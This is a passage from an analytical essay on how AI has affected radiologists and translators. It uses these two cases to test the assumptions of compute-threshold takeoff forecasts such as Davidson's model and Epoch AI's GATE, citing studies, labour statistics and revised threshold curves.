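A year after the forecast, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) seemed to confirm part of it. The researchers, at Stanford, trained a neural network on about 99,000 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, then compared it with four radiologists on 420 other X-rays from the same collection. Nobody had established which of these patients had pneumonia, so the researchers scored each of the five readers by how well its answers agreed with those of the other four. On this score, called F1, where 1 is perfect agreement, CheXNet got 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

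Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that CheXNet is more accurate than a panel of radiologists. This slightly overstates the result, since the best of the four radiologists scored higher than CheXNet, at 0.442. All the scores were low because radiologists often disagree about pneumonia. Neither CheXNet nor the radiologists could see the patient's history or a side view of the chest. Doctors need the side view for up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses.

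Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. Its score was the probability that it rated a patient with pneumonia higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A version trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

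Part of the higher score came from recognizing which hospital had taken the X-ray. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of the NIH ones, and a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. A network trained with more compute on the same X-rays could have learned this shortcut just as well.

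Accuracy didn't always fall. A version trained only at the NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.725 in Indiana, a difference that could be chance. But Mousa reports that some tools lose up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Of the tools approved in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 percent had data from only one.

### What happened to the profession

Mousa reported that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The total including interventional radiology, whose doctors use images to guide procedures, was 1,451 (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2025*, 2025). It rose about 2 percent to 1,478 in 2026 (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). The number of applicants fell in both years. Some students may have followed Hinton's advice. One radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worried that talk of replacement would make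 the shortage worse.

Pay has kept rising too. Mousa put the average at $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a different survey that gives $571,000 for 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent over the decade. At the Mayo Clinic it grew by 55 percent, to more than 400 (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*).

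The most dated part of Mousa's account is the number of approved tools. She counted over 700 radiology products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the end of March 2026 there were 1,164, about three-quarters of all the AI devices on the FDA's list, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*.

Radiologists use these tools far less than the number of approvals might suggest. Mousa cites an estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, reports that about 30 percent used it in routine work in 2025. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70 percent viewed AI tools positively, but only 46 percent said their accuracy met expectations. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist in Michigan who calls himself an AI optimist, said the tools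 gave him more decisions to make each day because he had to check their output.

### Tools that look for one thing

Most approved models are designed for one question about one kind of scan, such as whether a chest CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) shows a broken rib. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Mousa writes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but a minority of scans. Developers need many labelled examples to train a model, and hospitals have more of them for common scans.

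Narrow tools also miss what a person would notice from context. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Even if every tool answered its own question perfectly, someone would still have to look for everything else. These limits are a good explanation for why AI didn't take over reading scans in the decade after Hinton's forecast, but they don't explain why hospitals hired more radiologists.

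### Time spent on other work

Reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. If AI did all the reading instantly, each of these radiologists could handle about 1.6 times as much work, and a hospital with a fixed workload would need only 64 percent of them. So these other duties limit how many radiologists AI could displace, but they wouldn't have prevented the loss of the other 36 percent of jobs.

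One of Mousa's readers objected that the 2012 figure doesn't describe the many radiologists who now work remotely and rarely speak to patients. Jeff Chang, who founded a company that makes AI for radiologists, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If the shift lasted ten hours, he had three to four minutes per study, which left little time for anything else. AI could threaten jobs like that much sooner than those of hospital radiologists.

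### Liability and payment

Even an accurate tool faces legal obstacles if no doctor checks its work. The FDA clears assistive tools when they perform as well as products already on the market, but the maker of a tool that works alone must also show that the tool rejects any scan it can't read reliably. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, and one insurer, Berkley, has an "Absolute AI Exclusion" clause. Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

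Payment rules may matter even more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI sign the report would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee.

Payment rules can also spread a tool that doesn't help. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram (a breast X-ray) they read with an early form of detection software. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. How widely radiologists use a tool is therefore poor evidence of whether it can do the job,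 and this applies to their limited use of AI today.

The rules differ in Europe, where the European Union's AI law requires a radiologist to supervise diagnostic AI, according to Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist, in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*. The EU adopted that law only in 2024, so it can't explain what happened in the first eight years after the forecast.

### More scans

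When a task gets cheaper, people may want so much more of it that the total hours of work grow. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. For hours to grow, demand has to rise by a larger proportion than productivity. If radiologists can read twice as many scans in an hour, but doctors order only 50 percent more, hospitals need a quarter fewer hours of reading.

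Mousa's main example comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. In American hospitals, the median wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Long waits discourage patients and doctors from using scans, so faster reports should increase demand. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. If AI did all the reading for the hospital radiologists in the 2012 study, scans would have to increase by 56 percent to keep them all busy.

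The switch to digital doesn't prove that AI will have the same effect. Scanners also improved in those years, which made new uses possible, such as whole-body CT scans for accident victims. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, but AI can't yet explain much of that growth, because most radiologists don't use it routinely. Americans were also getting older, and older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else. Doctors in emergency departments also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

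AI may also increase demand less usefully, through false alarms. Álvaro Palazón, another Spanish radiologist, told Xataka that AI often mistakes a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour, which can lead to more tests. Any further growth in the San Francisco Bay Area also requires people to run the scanners, and O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report a shortage of 600 imaging technologists there.

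### Where AI did change the work

The best evidence of AI taking over some of the reading comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI sent the mammograms it rated riskier to two radiologists and the rest to one, and highlighted suspicious areas.

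*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found and the amount of mammogram reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last screening.

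| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

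In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI did 44 percent less reading and found more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI didn't raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20 percent, and it showed that. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

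Radiologists made about 1.15 readings per woman with AI, compared with 2.07 without it. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so AI reduced only the readings beyond the first, by about 86 percent. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is normally no second reading to remove.

AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that in a second Swedish study, from the Karolinska Institute, AI did about as well as two radiologists, whether it worked alone or with one radiologist. But screening programmes may use the time they save to screen more women. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of AI in Germany's programme, new guidelines also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies, which will probably increase the workload.

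Regulators have approved a few systems that work without a doctor. IDx-DR looks for eye damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. In a trial with 900 people, it caught 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must refer patients to a specialist when the photographs are poor. Its maker pays for damages if a clinic follows these rules and the software is wrong. Eye specialists normally read these photographs, so IDx-DR does none of a radiologist's work, although Mousa counts it among radiology tools. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink was approved in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal.

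### Was Hinton wrong or early?

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists working with AI to interpret most medical images within a few years. This is a much weaker claim than his original one, which was a reason to stop training radiologists.

Others might reply that the narrow tools were never a fair test, and that general image models have since removed their main weakness. Mousa accepts that models trained for many tasks may cover more findings. The FDA has begun to clear products based on such models, including Aidoc's CARE, which IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts as a landmark clearance. Palazón says that on emergency X-rays of the chest and of bones and joints, AI is now about as good as a general radiologist, though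 worse than a specialist. Emergency doctors in Spain already use it when there aren't enough radiologists. AI could therefore take work from radiologists by helping other doctors do it, without working alone.

Better models don't solve the problem of how people should work with them. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* that even an AI that beats an expert on average will make some mistakes a person wouldn't. The radiologist has to spot those few errors among many correct answers. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast specialists who used early detection software found only about half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it found 68 percent. Many of those using the software seemed to assume that a film was clean if it flagged nothing.

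General models also don't change who pays or who is liable. If Medicare still requires a physician's final reading, a model that covers every finding will save American hospitals time, but they will need a radiologist to sign each report.

### Radiology and the four claims

The case counts most against the claim that replacement follows at once. A defender of threshold models could reply that Davidson's threshold requires the change to be profitable, and that giving the final reading to AI usually isn't profitable under Medicare's rule, so the task hasn't crossed its threshold. But the threshold then depends on a payment rule as well as on AI.

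How well the evidence fits a sharp switch to automation depends on how a forecaster divides the work into tasks. If reading a mammogram is one task, AI took over less than half of it in Sweden. If the first and second readings are separate tasks, AI took over most of the second and none of the first, which is closer to what a threshold model predicts.

The case is weaker evidence against a fixed order of tasks. Developers concentrated on stroke and a few cancers partly because they had the data, but nobody has compared how much compute each finding needs. The case barely tests the claim that effective compute measures capability, because radiology tools have mostly been small. CheXNet, for example, can run on a single consumer graphics card. Zech and colleagues showed that the choice of hospitals in the training data affects how well a model works elsewhere, and a count of FLOP doesn't capture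 that effect. But we can't tell from their experiment how much a far larger model would have improved.

The growing number of radiologists doesn't contradict a threshold model either, because such a model assumes that people move to the tasks AI can't do. For radiologists, many of those tasks are part of the job they already have. One radiologist at the Mayo Clinic used to spend 15 to 30 minutes per examination measuring kidneys by hand. A radiologist who no longer has to do this can spend the time on another patient's scan.

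## What happened to translators?

Translators had less protection from AI than radiologists did. Machine translation costs almost nothing, takes seconds and doesn't need a doctor's signature. Most American translators don't need a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. If AI translates well enough, very little stops clients from using it.

### Did machines match human translators?

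Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) that their system translated news as well as professionals did, and better than amateurs hired online. By "parity" they meant that raters' scores for the machine and for the professionals didn't differ significantly. The raters were bilingual people recruited online, and they judged one sentence at a time.

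Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators human and machine translations of the same text and asked which conveyed the meaning better. On single sentences, the translators preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 cases in which they had a preference, a difference that could be chance. On whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178 cases, a significant difference. In one article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Systems that translate one sentence at a time can't avoid this kind of mistake, and raters can't notice it if they also see only one sentence.

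Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that some of the Chinese articles in the test were themselves translations. When they counted only articles originally written in Chinese, the machine no longer matched the professionals.

### Quality in 2025 and 2026

Language models can now read a whole document before translating it, and they do much better on tests like these. For the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, professionals marked the errors in translations of whole documents and scored each passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs and equalled or beat the human translation in ten. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them.

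The results varied a lot by language:

| Translation | Human score | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Different people judged each language pair, so scores can be compared only within a row. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and AI systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation also scored below 10 and the Maasai raters rarely agreed, so this result is weak evidence of what a good Maasai translator could do.

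The human translations weren't the best that professionals can produce either, because nobody edited them as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require. For Serbian, a researcher rechecked 40 documents because the first raters had overlooked made-up words and marked down some systems for using the wrong alphabet. She still found errors in a smaller share of Gemini's words (5.8 percent) than of the human translator's (7.8 percent), though the human translator had slightly more passages that were especially idiomatic.

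Speech was the hardest type of text to translate, probably because the systems worked from faulty automatic transcripts. Surprisingly, fiction got the highest scores. But the English story was by an amateur, and raters who look for errors may give full marks to a translation that is correct but dull.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker because less of it comes from human judges. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses an AI judge to rank systems in 21 language pairs, and strong general models such as GPT 5.5 rank near the top. But in 2025, one system came first in nearly every language pair on automatic scores and did considerably worse with human judges, perhaps because its developers had used similar scores to train it. Human judgments also have limits as a standard. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that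 human judges often disagree, and that on some tasks AI agrees with them as well as they agree with each other.

AI is still weak on specialist vocabulary. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* reports that in a 2026 competition on translating scientific texts from English to Turkish, models were well behind human experts at using the right terms. A small 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task corrected translations better than GPT-5.2. This is another reason to doubt that one measure of compute can predict which system will do a job best.

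### How many jobs?

The most careful study of translators' jobs concerns Google Translate, not chatbots. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) found that American areas where more people used Google Translate had weaker employment of translators. The underlying paper compared 695 local labour markets after Google released the app in 2010.

This comparison could mislead if, say, areas with many immigrants both used the app more and needed more translators. The researchers also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but shouldn't affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Writing for Convoco, Frey estimates that machine translation prevented about 28,000 jobs from appearing between 2010 and 2023. The total is less certain than the direction of the effect,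 because translators can work remotely and a job lost in one city may reappear in another.

The official figures cover translators, who work with text, together with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language:

| Year | Jobs in the United States | Median pay of employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58,400 | $43,300 |
| 2016 | 68,200 | $46,120 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | $57,090 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | $60,170 |

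Between 2010 and 2023 the number of jobs rose by about 20,000. If Frey's estimate is right, it would have risen by about 48,000 without machine translation. So machine translation was already holding back employment, though the total alone doesn't show it.

The number then fell by about 6 percent in two years. The trade publication Slator reports that 32 percent of translators and interpreters were self-employed in 2023 and 28 percent in 2025. That implies that the number of self-employed workers fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,000. Almost all of the decline was therefore among the self-employed, whom the pay figures exclude.

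Some large employers have cut much more. According to HK01's *翻譯員遭AI搶飯碗收入暴跌70% 業者揭潤飾文稿真相*, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said technology had reduced the fund's staff of translators and interpreters from 200 to 50. These figures don't measure how much work the fund now sends to outside contractors. The same article reports that Timothy McKeon, an Irish-language translator who depended on work for the European Union, has lost about 70 percent of his income.

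### Less pay for correcting machines

Pay for translators and interpreters employed in the United States has risen, but more slowly than pay for other workers. According to Slator, the median interpreter or translator earned 29 percent more than the median American worker in 2018 and 18 percent more in 2025. Pay in the occupation rose 21 percent over those seven years while consumer prices rose about 28 percent, so its buying power fell.

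Freelancers seem to have done worse. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income, according to CNN's *Like digging ‘your own professional grave’* (2026). People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey. Arab48's *تراجع الفرص وانخفاض الأجور* (2026) reports that 84 percent of respondents to a 2025 British survey expected lower demand and pay, though expectations are weaker evidence than reported losses.

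Much of the remaining work is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. In China, machines do nearly 30 percent of translation jobs alone, and people post-edit about another 40 percent, according to an industry report cited in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). The number of Chinese translators still grew by 0.9 percent, to 6.87 million.

Suppose a translator translates 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word and earns $250. An agency then offers her 5 cents a word to correct machine drafts. If she can correct 4,000 words a day, she is 60 percent more productive but earns only $200. If cheaper translation also leads clients to order 60 percent more text, the number of jobs can stay the same while each translator earns a fifth less.

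According to Arab48, Laura Radosh, a translator in Berlin, says that most of her offers are now for correcting machine output, which takes a long time and pays less. In China, the usual rate has fallen to 150 to 200 yuan or less per 1,000 characters, according to 虎嗅's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026). It compares this with 350 to 500 yuan in 2017, but that was the rate for high-end work, so the fall for ordinary translation is probably smaller.

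Correcting machine drafts may also help automate the rest of a translator's job. Each correction pairs the machine's mistake with an expert's fix, the kind of record that disputed insurance claims lack. McKeon turns this work down because he thinks he would be training his replacement.

### Work that people kept

Most American states require court interpreters to have a certificate, so a court can't simply switch to an app. But a bill in Wisconsin would let courts use AI translation in some cases, and interpreters have protested the bill, according to 聯合新聞網's *不是危言聳聽！CNN示警：「1工作」正被AI快速吞噬 收入暴跌7成*.

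Translation mistakes can do more harm in medicine than in travel. A patient who misunderstands a dose may be badly hurt, and can't check the translation without knowing the other language. Hospitals therefore have a reason to pay someone who can ask the patient a question when an answer makes no sense. Anna, who runs a Chinese translation company, now concentrates on medical work, according to 虎嗅. She can charge 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, up from 3,500 in 2017, and says clients also pay for confidentiality.

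Live interpreting is generally harder to automate than text translation because the interpreter has to follow unclear speech and react at once. But cheap AI subtitles have taken over small and medium-sized events in China. Interpreting orders in China have fallen by at least 20 percent, though some of that fall is due to foreign companies doing less business there.

Literary translators keep work for a different reason. Readers want the author's voice, and AI tends to choose familiar phrasing. But some publishers already have human editors revise AI drafts of light fiction. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, says that no reputable publisher would print unedited machine output. Even if he is right, publishers might need only an editor.

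### Did translators survive?

In June 2024 Michigan Public reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs" hadn't arrived, which was a fair description of the figures at the time. *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (Marques, 2023) reported that job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries had also held steady from 2015 to 2019.

As of late 2026, "survived" is accurate for the occupation as a whole but misleading for people who translate ordinary text. The total includes interpreters in schools, hospitals and courts, and video calls are increasing demand for sign language interpreters, so it can hide a larger fall in written translation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 2 percent more jobs by 2035. In 2010 it expected growth of 42 percent by 2020, to 83,000 jobs, but employment was still below that in 2023.

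The damage may be greatest for beginners. Translators used to learn on simple, cheap jobs, and machines now do many of these. 虎嗅 describes clients who hire only experienced people, so newcomers can't gain experience. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the best-known translation schools, will close its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. Many people blame AI, although schools also close programmes for other reasons.

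### Why radiologists did better

Radiologists' pay rose by almost half in a decade, while translators' pay did not keep up with inflation. Licensing explains part of the difference. Medicare pays for a scan only if a physician does the final reading, but a company can publish a machine-translated manual without anyone's approval. Court interpreters, who need a certificate, are in a position more like that of radiologists.

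A missed tumour is always serious, but mistakes in product descriptions or hotel reviews also tend to do little harm, so by the break-even rule AI can take over this work while still making many of them.

Demand grew for both radiology and translation. Every additional scan still needed a radiologist, but much of the additional translation is of web pages and messages that nobody would have paid a person to translate, and machines do all of it. Frey reports that the translation industry's revenue grew even as machine translation held back job growth.

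The most important difference may be who decides whether to use AI. Radiologists use it within their own job and can ignore it if it wastes their time. In translation, the client or agency decides, and can pay a translator half the usual price to edit a machine draft or not hire a translator at all.

Translation therefore fits the claim of quick replacement better than radiology does, at least for cheap text, but it fits the claim of quick redeployment badly. Radiologists who save time on one scan can read another. But of the four translators in the article 虎嗅 published, one moved to a compliance job at a drug company and another to a customer experience job, and both now translate or interpret only on the side.

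## What changes in a forecast when the assumption is relaxed?

Radiologists kept their work while many translators lost theirs, so no single correction would make a threshold model fit both. But a forecaster can relax one part of the assumption at a time and see which way the forecast moves, and how far. The two most important results are the date by which AI can do every cognitive task and the length of the transition, the time from AI that can readily automate 20 percent of those tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The same change can bring the date closer and make the transition longer.

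### Slower deployment

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about five years in the Full Takeoff Model. It takes about 12 if AI never helps with research or production and only human investment drives progress. Delays in deploying AI can therefore add at most about seven years, as long as investors keep spending at the same pace.

A simplified example shows how much of that limit a short lag uses up. Suppose the transition would take eight years at a steady pace, and the share of research tasks AI can do, x, rises evenly from zero to 100 percent along the way. Suppose also that research speeds up by the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x). If labs use each new ability at once, the transition takes four years. With a one-year lag it takes about 5.4 years, and with a two-year lag about 6.2. A lag adds more than its own length because it also slows the research that leads to the next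 model.

Adoption lags elsewhere in the economy slow AI progress much less. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate equations for goods and services, hardware research, and software research, and ordinary companies appear only in the first. They affect AI progress through the money available for chips. If automation raises economic growth from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. That adds less than 0.02 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute, which typically grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. If insurers take ten years to adopt AI, the gains in output come much later, but the date when AI can do everything barely changes.

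This conclusion depends on what makes investors recognize AI's potential. Davidson mentions two possibilities, impressive demonstrations and revenue from AI products. Demonstrations don't require anyone to deploy AI. But if investors wait for revenue, slow adoption in ordinary offices delays the investment boom, and compute crosses every later threshold later.

Delays in moving workers also push full automation back, because fewer of the people whom AI displaces go on to improve AI.

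If lags shrink as AI improves, AI's effects on the economy arrive closer together. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says the speed of these effects is probably the more important question, but that his framework is most reliable for predicting AI's abilities.

### Davidson's own correction

Davidson reports 10,000 runs of the simulation, with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. He then used his judgment to lengthen the transition by about 30 percent, to allow for lags and data gathering. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a transition of less than a year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump instead of improving continuously.

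| Percentile | Length of transition in the simulation | After his adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The adjustments for lags and jumps nearly cancel at the median but widen the range of outcomes. The slowest tenth of cases now last at least 20 years instead of 12.5, so looking only at the median would understate how much lags matter. The adjustment for jumps rests on less evidence than the one for lags. Davidson finds the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing, but gives about a 6 percent chance to a jump around the human level that delivers more than ten years of progress at once.

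### Thresholds that move or don't exist

Missing data could move Davidson's forecast either way, and the supply of data could shrink. Publishers can withdraw their archives, courts can restrict training on copyrighted books, and doctors' organisations can resist the use of medical records. If the supply shrank, a task's threshold would rise over time, which a fixed list of thresholds can't represent.

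For some tasks, no amount of compute may be enough with the methods of 2020, because AI first needs a new idea. Progress on those tasks would stop while compute kept growing. When the idea arrived, there might already be far more compute than the tasks needed, and AI would learn many of them at once. A forecast that allows for this would have automation arrive later and more suddenly. In 2023, sceptics commonly gave abstract reasoning as the example. That example is weaker now, since by mid-2026 the best models had probably overtaken the average person on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but the same thing could still happen with other abilities.

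Companies may also adopt AI that is worse than their staff because it is much cheaper. Automating half of all tasks might then raise output 1.5-fold, instead of at least twofold as in Davidson's formula. If training budgets were a quarter smaller as a result, a training run of a given size would be delayed by only about three months, assuming runs grow by half an order of magnitude a year. The same shortfall inside AI research would matter more, because research would run at 1.5 times its old speed instead of twice, year after year.

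### Redrawing the curve

In the Full Takeoff Model, a pessimistic forecaster who raises the compute needed to automate all tasks to 10³⁹ FLOP, but keeps the compute needed to automate 20 percent of them at 10³², unintentionally lowers the thresholds of the easiest tasks. In the simulation, this brings the surge in AI investment forward by about two and a half years.

One repair is to tie the easy tasks to the 20 percent point alone. Let T be the full requirement and L the requirement for 20 percent of tasks. The revised thresholds are:

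- 50 percent of tasks: 0.00508 × T + 0.99492 × L
- 10 percent: 0.139 × L
- 5 percent: 0.037 × L
- 0 percent: 0.01 × L

These multipliers reproduce Davidson's curve almost exactly at his best guesses, so the two versions differ only when a forecaster departs from them:

| Share of tasks | Best guess, either curve (FLOP) | Harder last tasks, original curve | Harder last tasks, revised curve |
|---|---|---|---|
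| 100 percent | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50 percent | 5.2 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ | 5.1 × 10³⁶ |
| 20 percent | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10 percent | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5 percent | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |

On the revised curve, the pessimistic forecaster's investment surge comes at the same time as before, but her transition lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. Some of the difference may come from the 50 percent point, which is about 50 times higher on the revised curve, rather than from the easy tasks the revision was meant to fix.

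Suppose instead that a training trick makes AI that can do 20 percent of tasks almost able to do the rest, so that the requirement for full automation falls to 10³². On the original curve, every threshold becomes 10³². Investors then wake up three years later than in the best guess, full automation comes a little over a year earlier, and the transition takes about nine months. On the revised curve, the transition is about as short, but investors wake up on schedule and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier than in the best guess. The shape of the curve below 20 percent, for which there is hardly any evidence, therefore moves the date of full automation by more than two years.

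One argument for the original curve is that if the harder tasks are close together on the compute scale, the easier ones may be too. The revised curve does not allow for that possibility. Neither curve is based on measured thresholds. Davidson's best guess puts the first 20 percent of tasks within two orders of magnitude of compute and the rest within four. Making the lower range about as wide as the upper one would bring full automation forward by a little over two years.

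### When the inputs move together

Davidson concludes from the simulation that, for a given full requirement, a wider gap generally makes the transition slower but brings full automation sooner, because AI that can do the easy tasks arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

This holds if nothing else changes, but the reasons for a wide gap may affect other inputs. If the gap is wide because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the remaining human tasks would probably do more to limit the gains from automating the others, and long "thinking" by AI might cost too much to be worthwhile. To represent this, a forecaster can widen the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷, lower ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25, and switch off the trade-off between training and inference. Full automation then comes later than under the best-guess settings, even though it still requires 10³⁶ FLOP. The change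 in ρ alone cuts the largest possible gain from automating half of research from eightfold to about 3.5-fold.

Missing data could link the inputs in a similar way. If AI took over the easy tasks and then stalled on the rest for lack of data, disappointed investors might cut spending, and the slow transition would delay full automation.

New tasks cause a related problem. Davidson includes them by lowering ρ and counting them in the full requirement. But then the requirement depends on how many new tasks people have invented by the time AI reaches it, and that number depends on the date the model is supposed to forecast.

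### One number for every pair of tasks

*GATE* also assumes a fixed substitution parameter, ρ, which the economist Ben Golub considers its main limitation in a largely favourable review published by Epoch AI. He expects ρ to change as AI improves. For example, AI that handles routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but better AI might manage or replace them. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changes over time or differs greatly across the economy.

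He also asks what happens when automation creates work, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed, and whether software progress might level off instead of growing exponentially. He questions the assumption that a larger model needs less inference on a hard task, since the largest models usually have the highest price per token. Larger models may solve problems more directly, but he wanted Epoch AI to explain this explicitly.

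In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) make the objection about ρ more concrete. A single value of ρ means that trimming hedges and driving a bus substitute for each other exactly as well as any other two tasks. They also see no justification for the shape of the curve from compute to automation, and wish Epoch AI had thought more about it than about the details of chip investment. AI now produces the transcript of their show, they note, but they probably wouldn't have had one without AI, so automating the task freed nobody to do anything else.

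Under its default settings at the time, *GATE* projected that world output would grow by 23 percent in 2027. Two economists put the chance of this at about one in a thousand, because housing, clinical trials and hand mining can't speed up so quickly. They are mainly objecting to the model's omission of lags. Epoch AI reports that even with bottlenecks between tasks, growth during automation is two to 20 times the recent 3 percent a year.

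*GATE* claims to cover the intensive margin of automation as well as the extensive one. Epoch AI uses "intensive margin" to mean running more digital workers on tasks that AI has already taken over, not AI doing part of a task while people do the rest. Using this setting therefore doesn't relax the assumption of a sharp switch.

### Models with a softer switch

Forecasters of AI research have gone further in softening the assumption. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes a model whose requirement for full automation of coding comes from extrapolating METR's time horizons, not from estimates of the brain's computing power. Each coding task still has a threshold, E, but passing it doesn't hand the whole task to AI. The labour on a task is

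human labour + η × compute for AI

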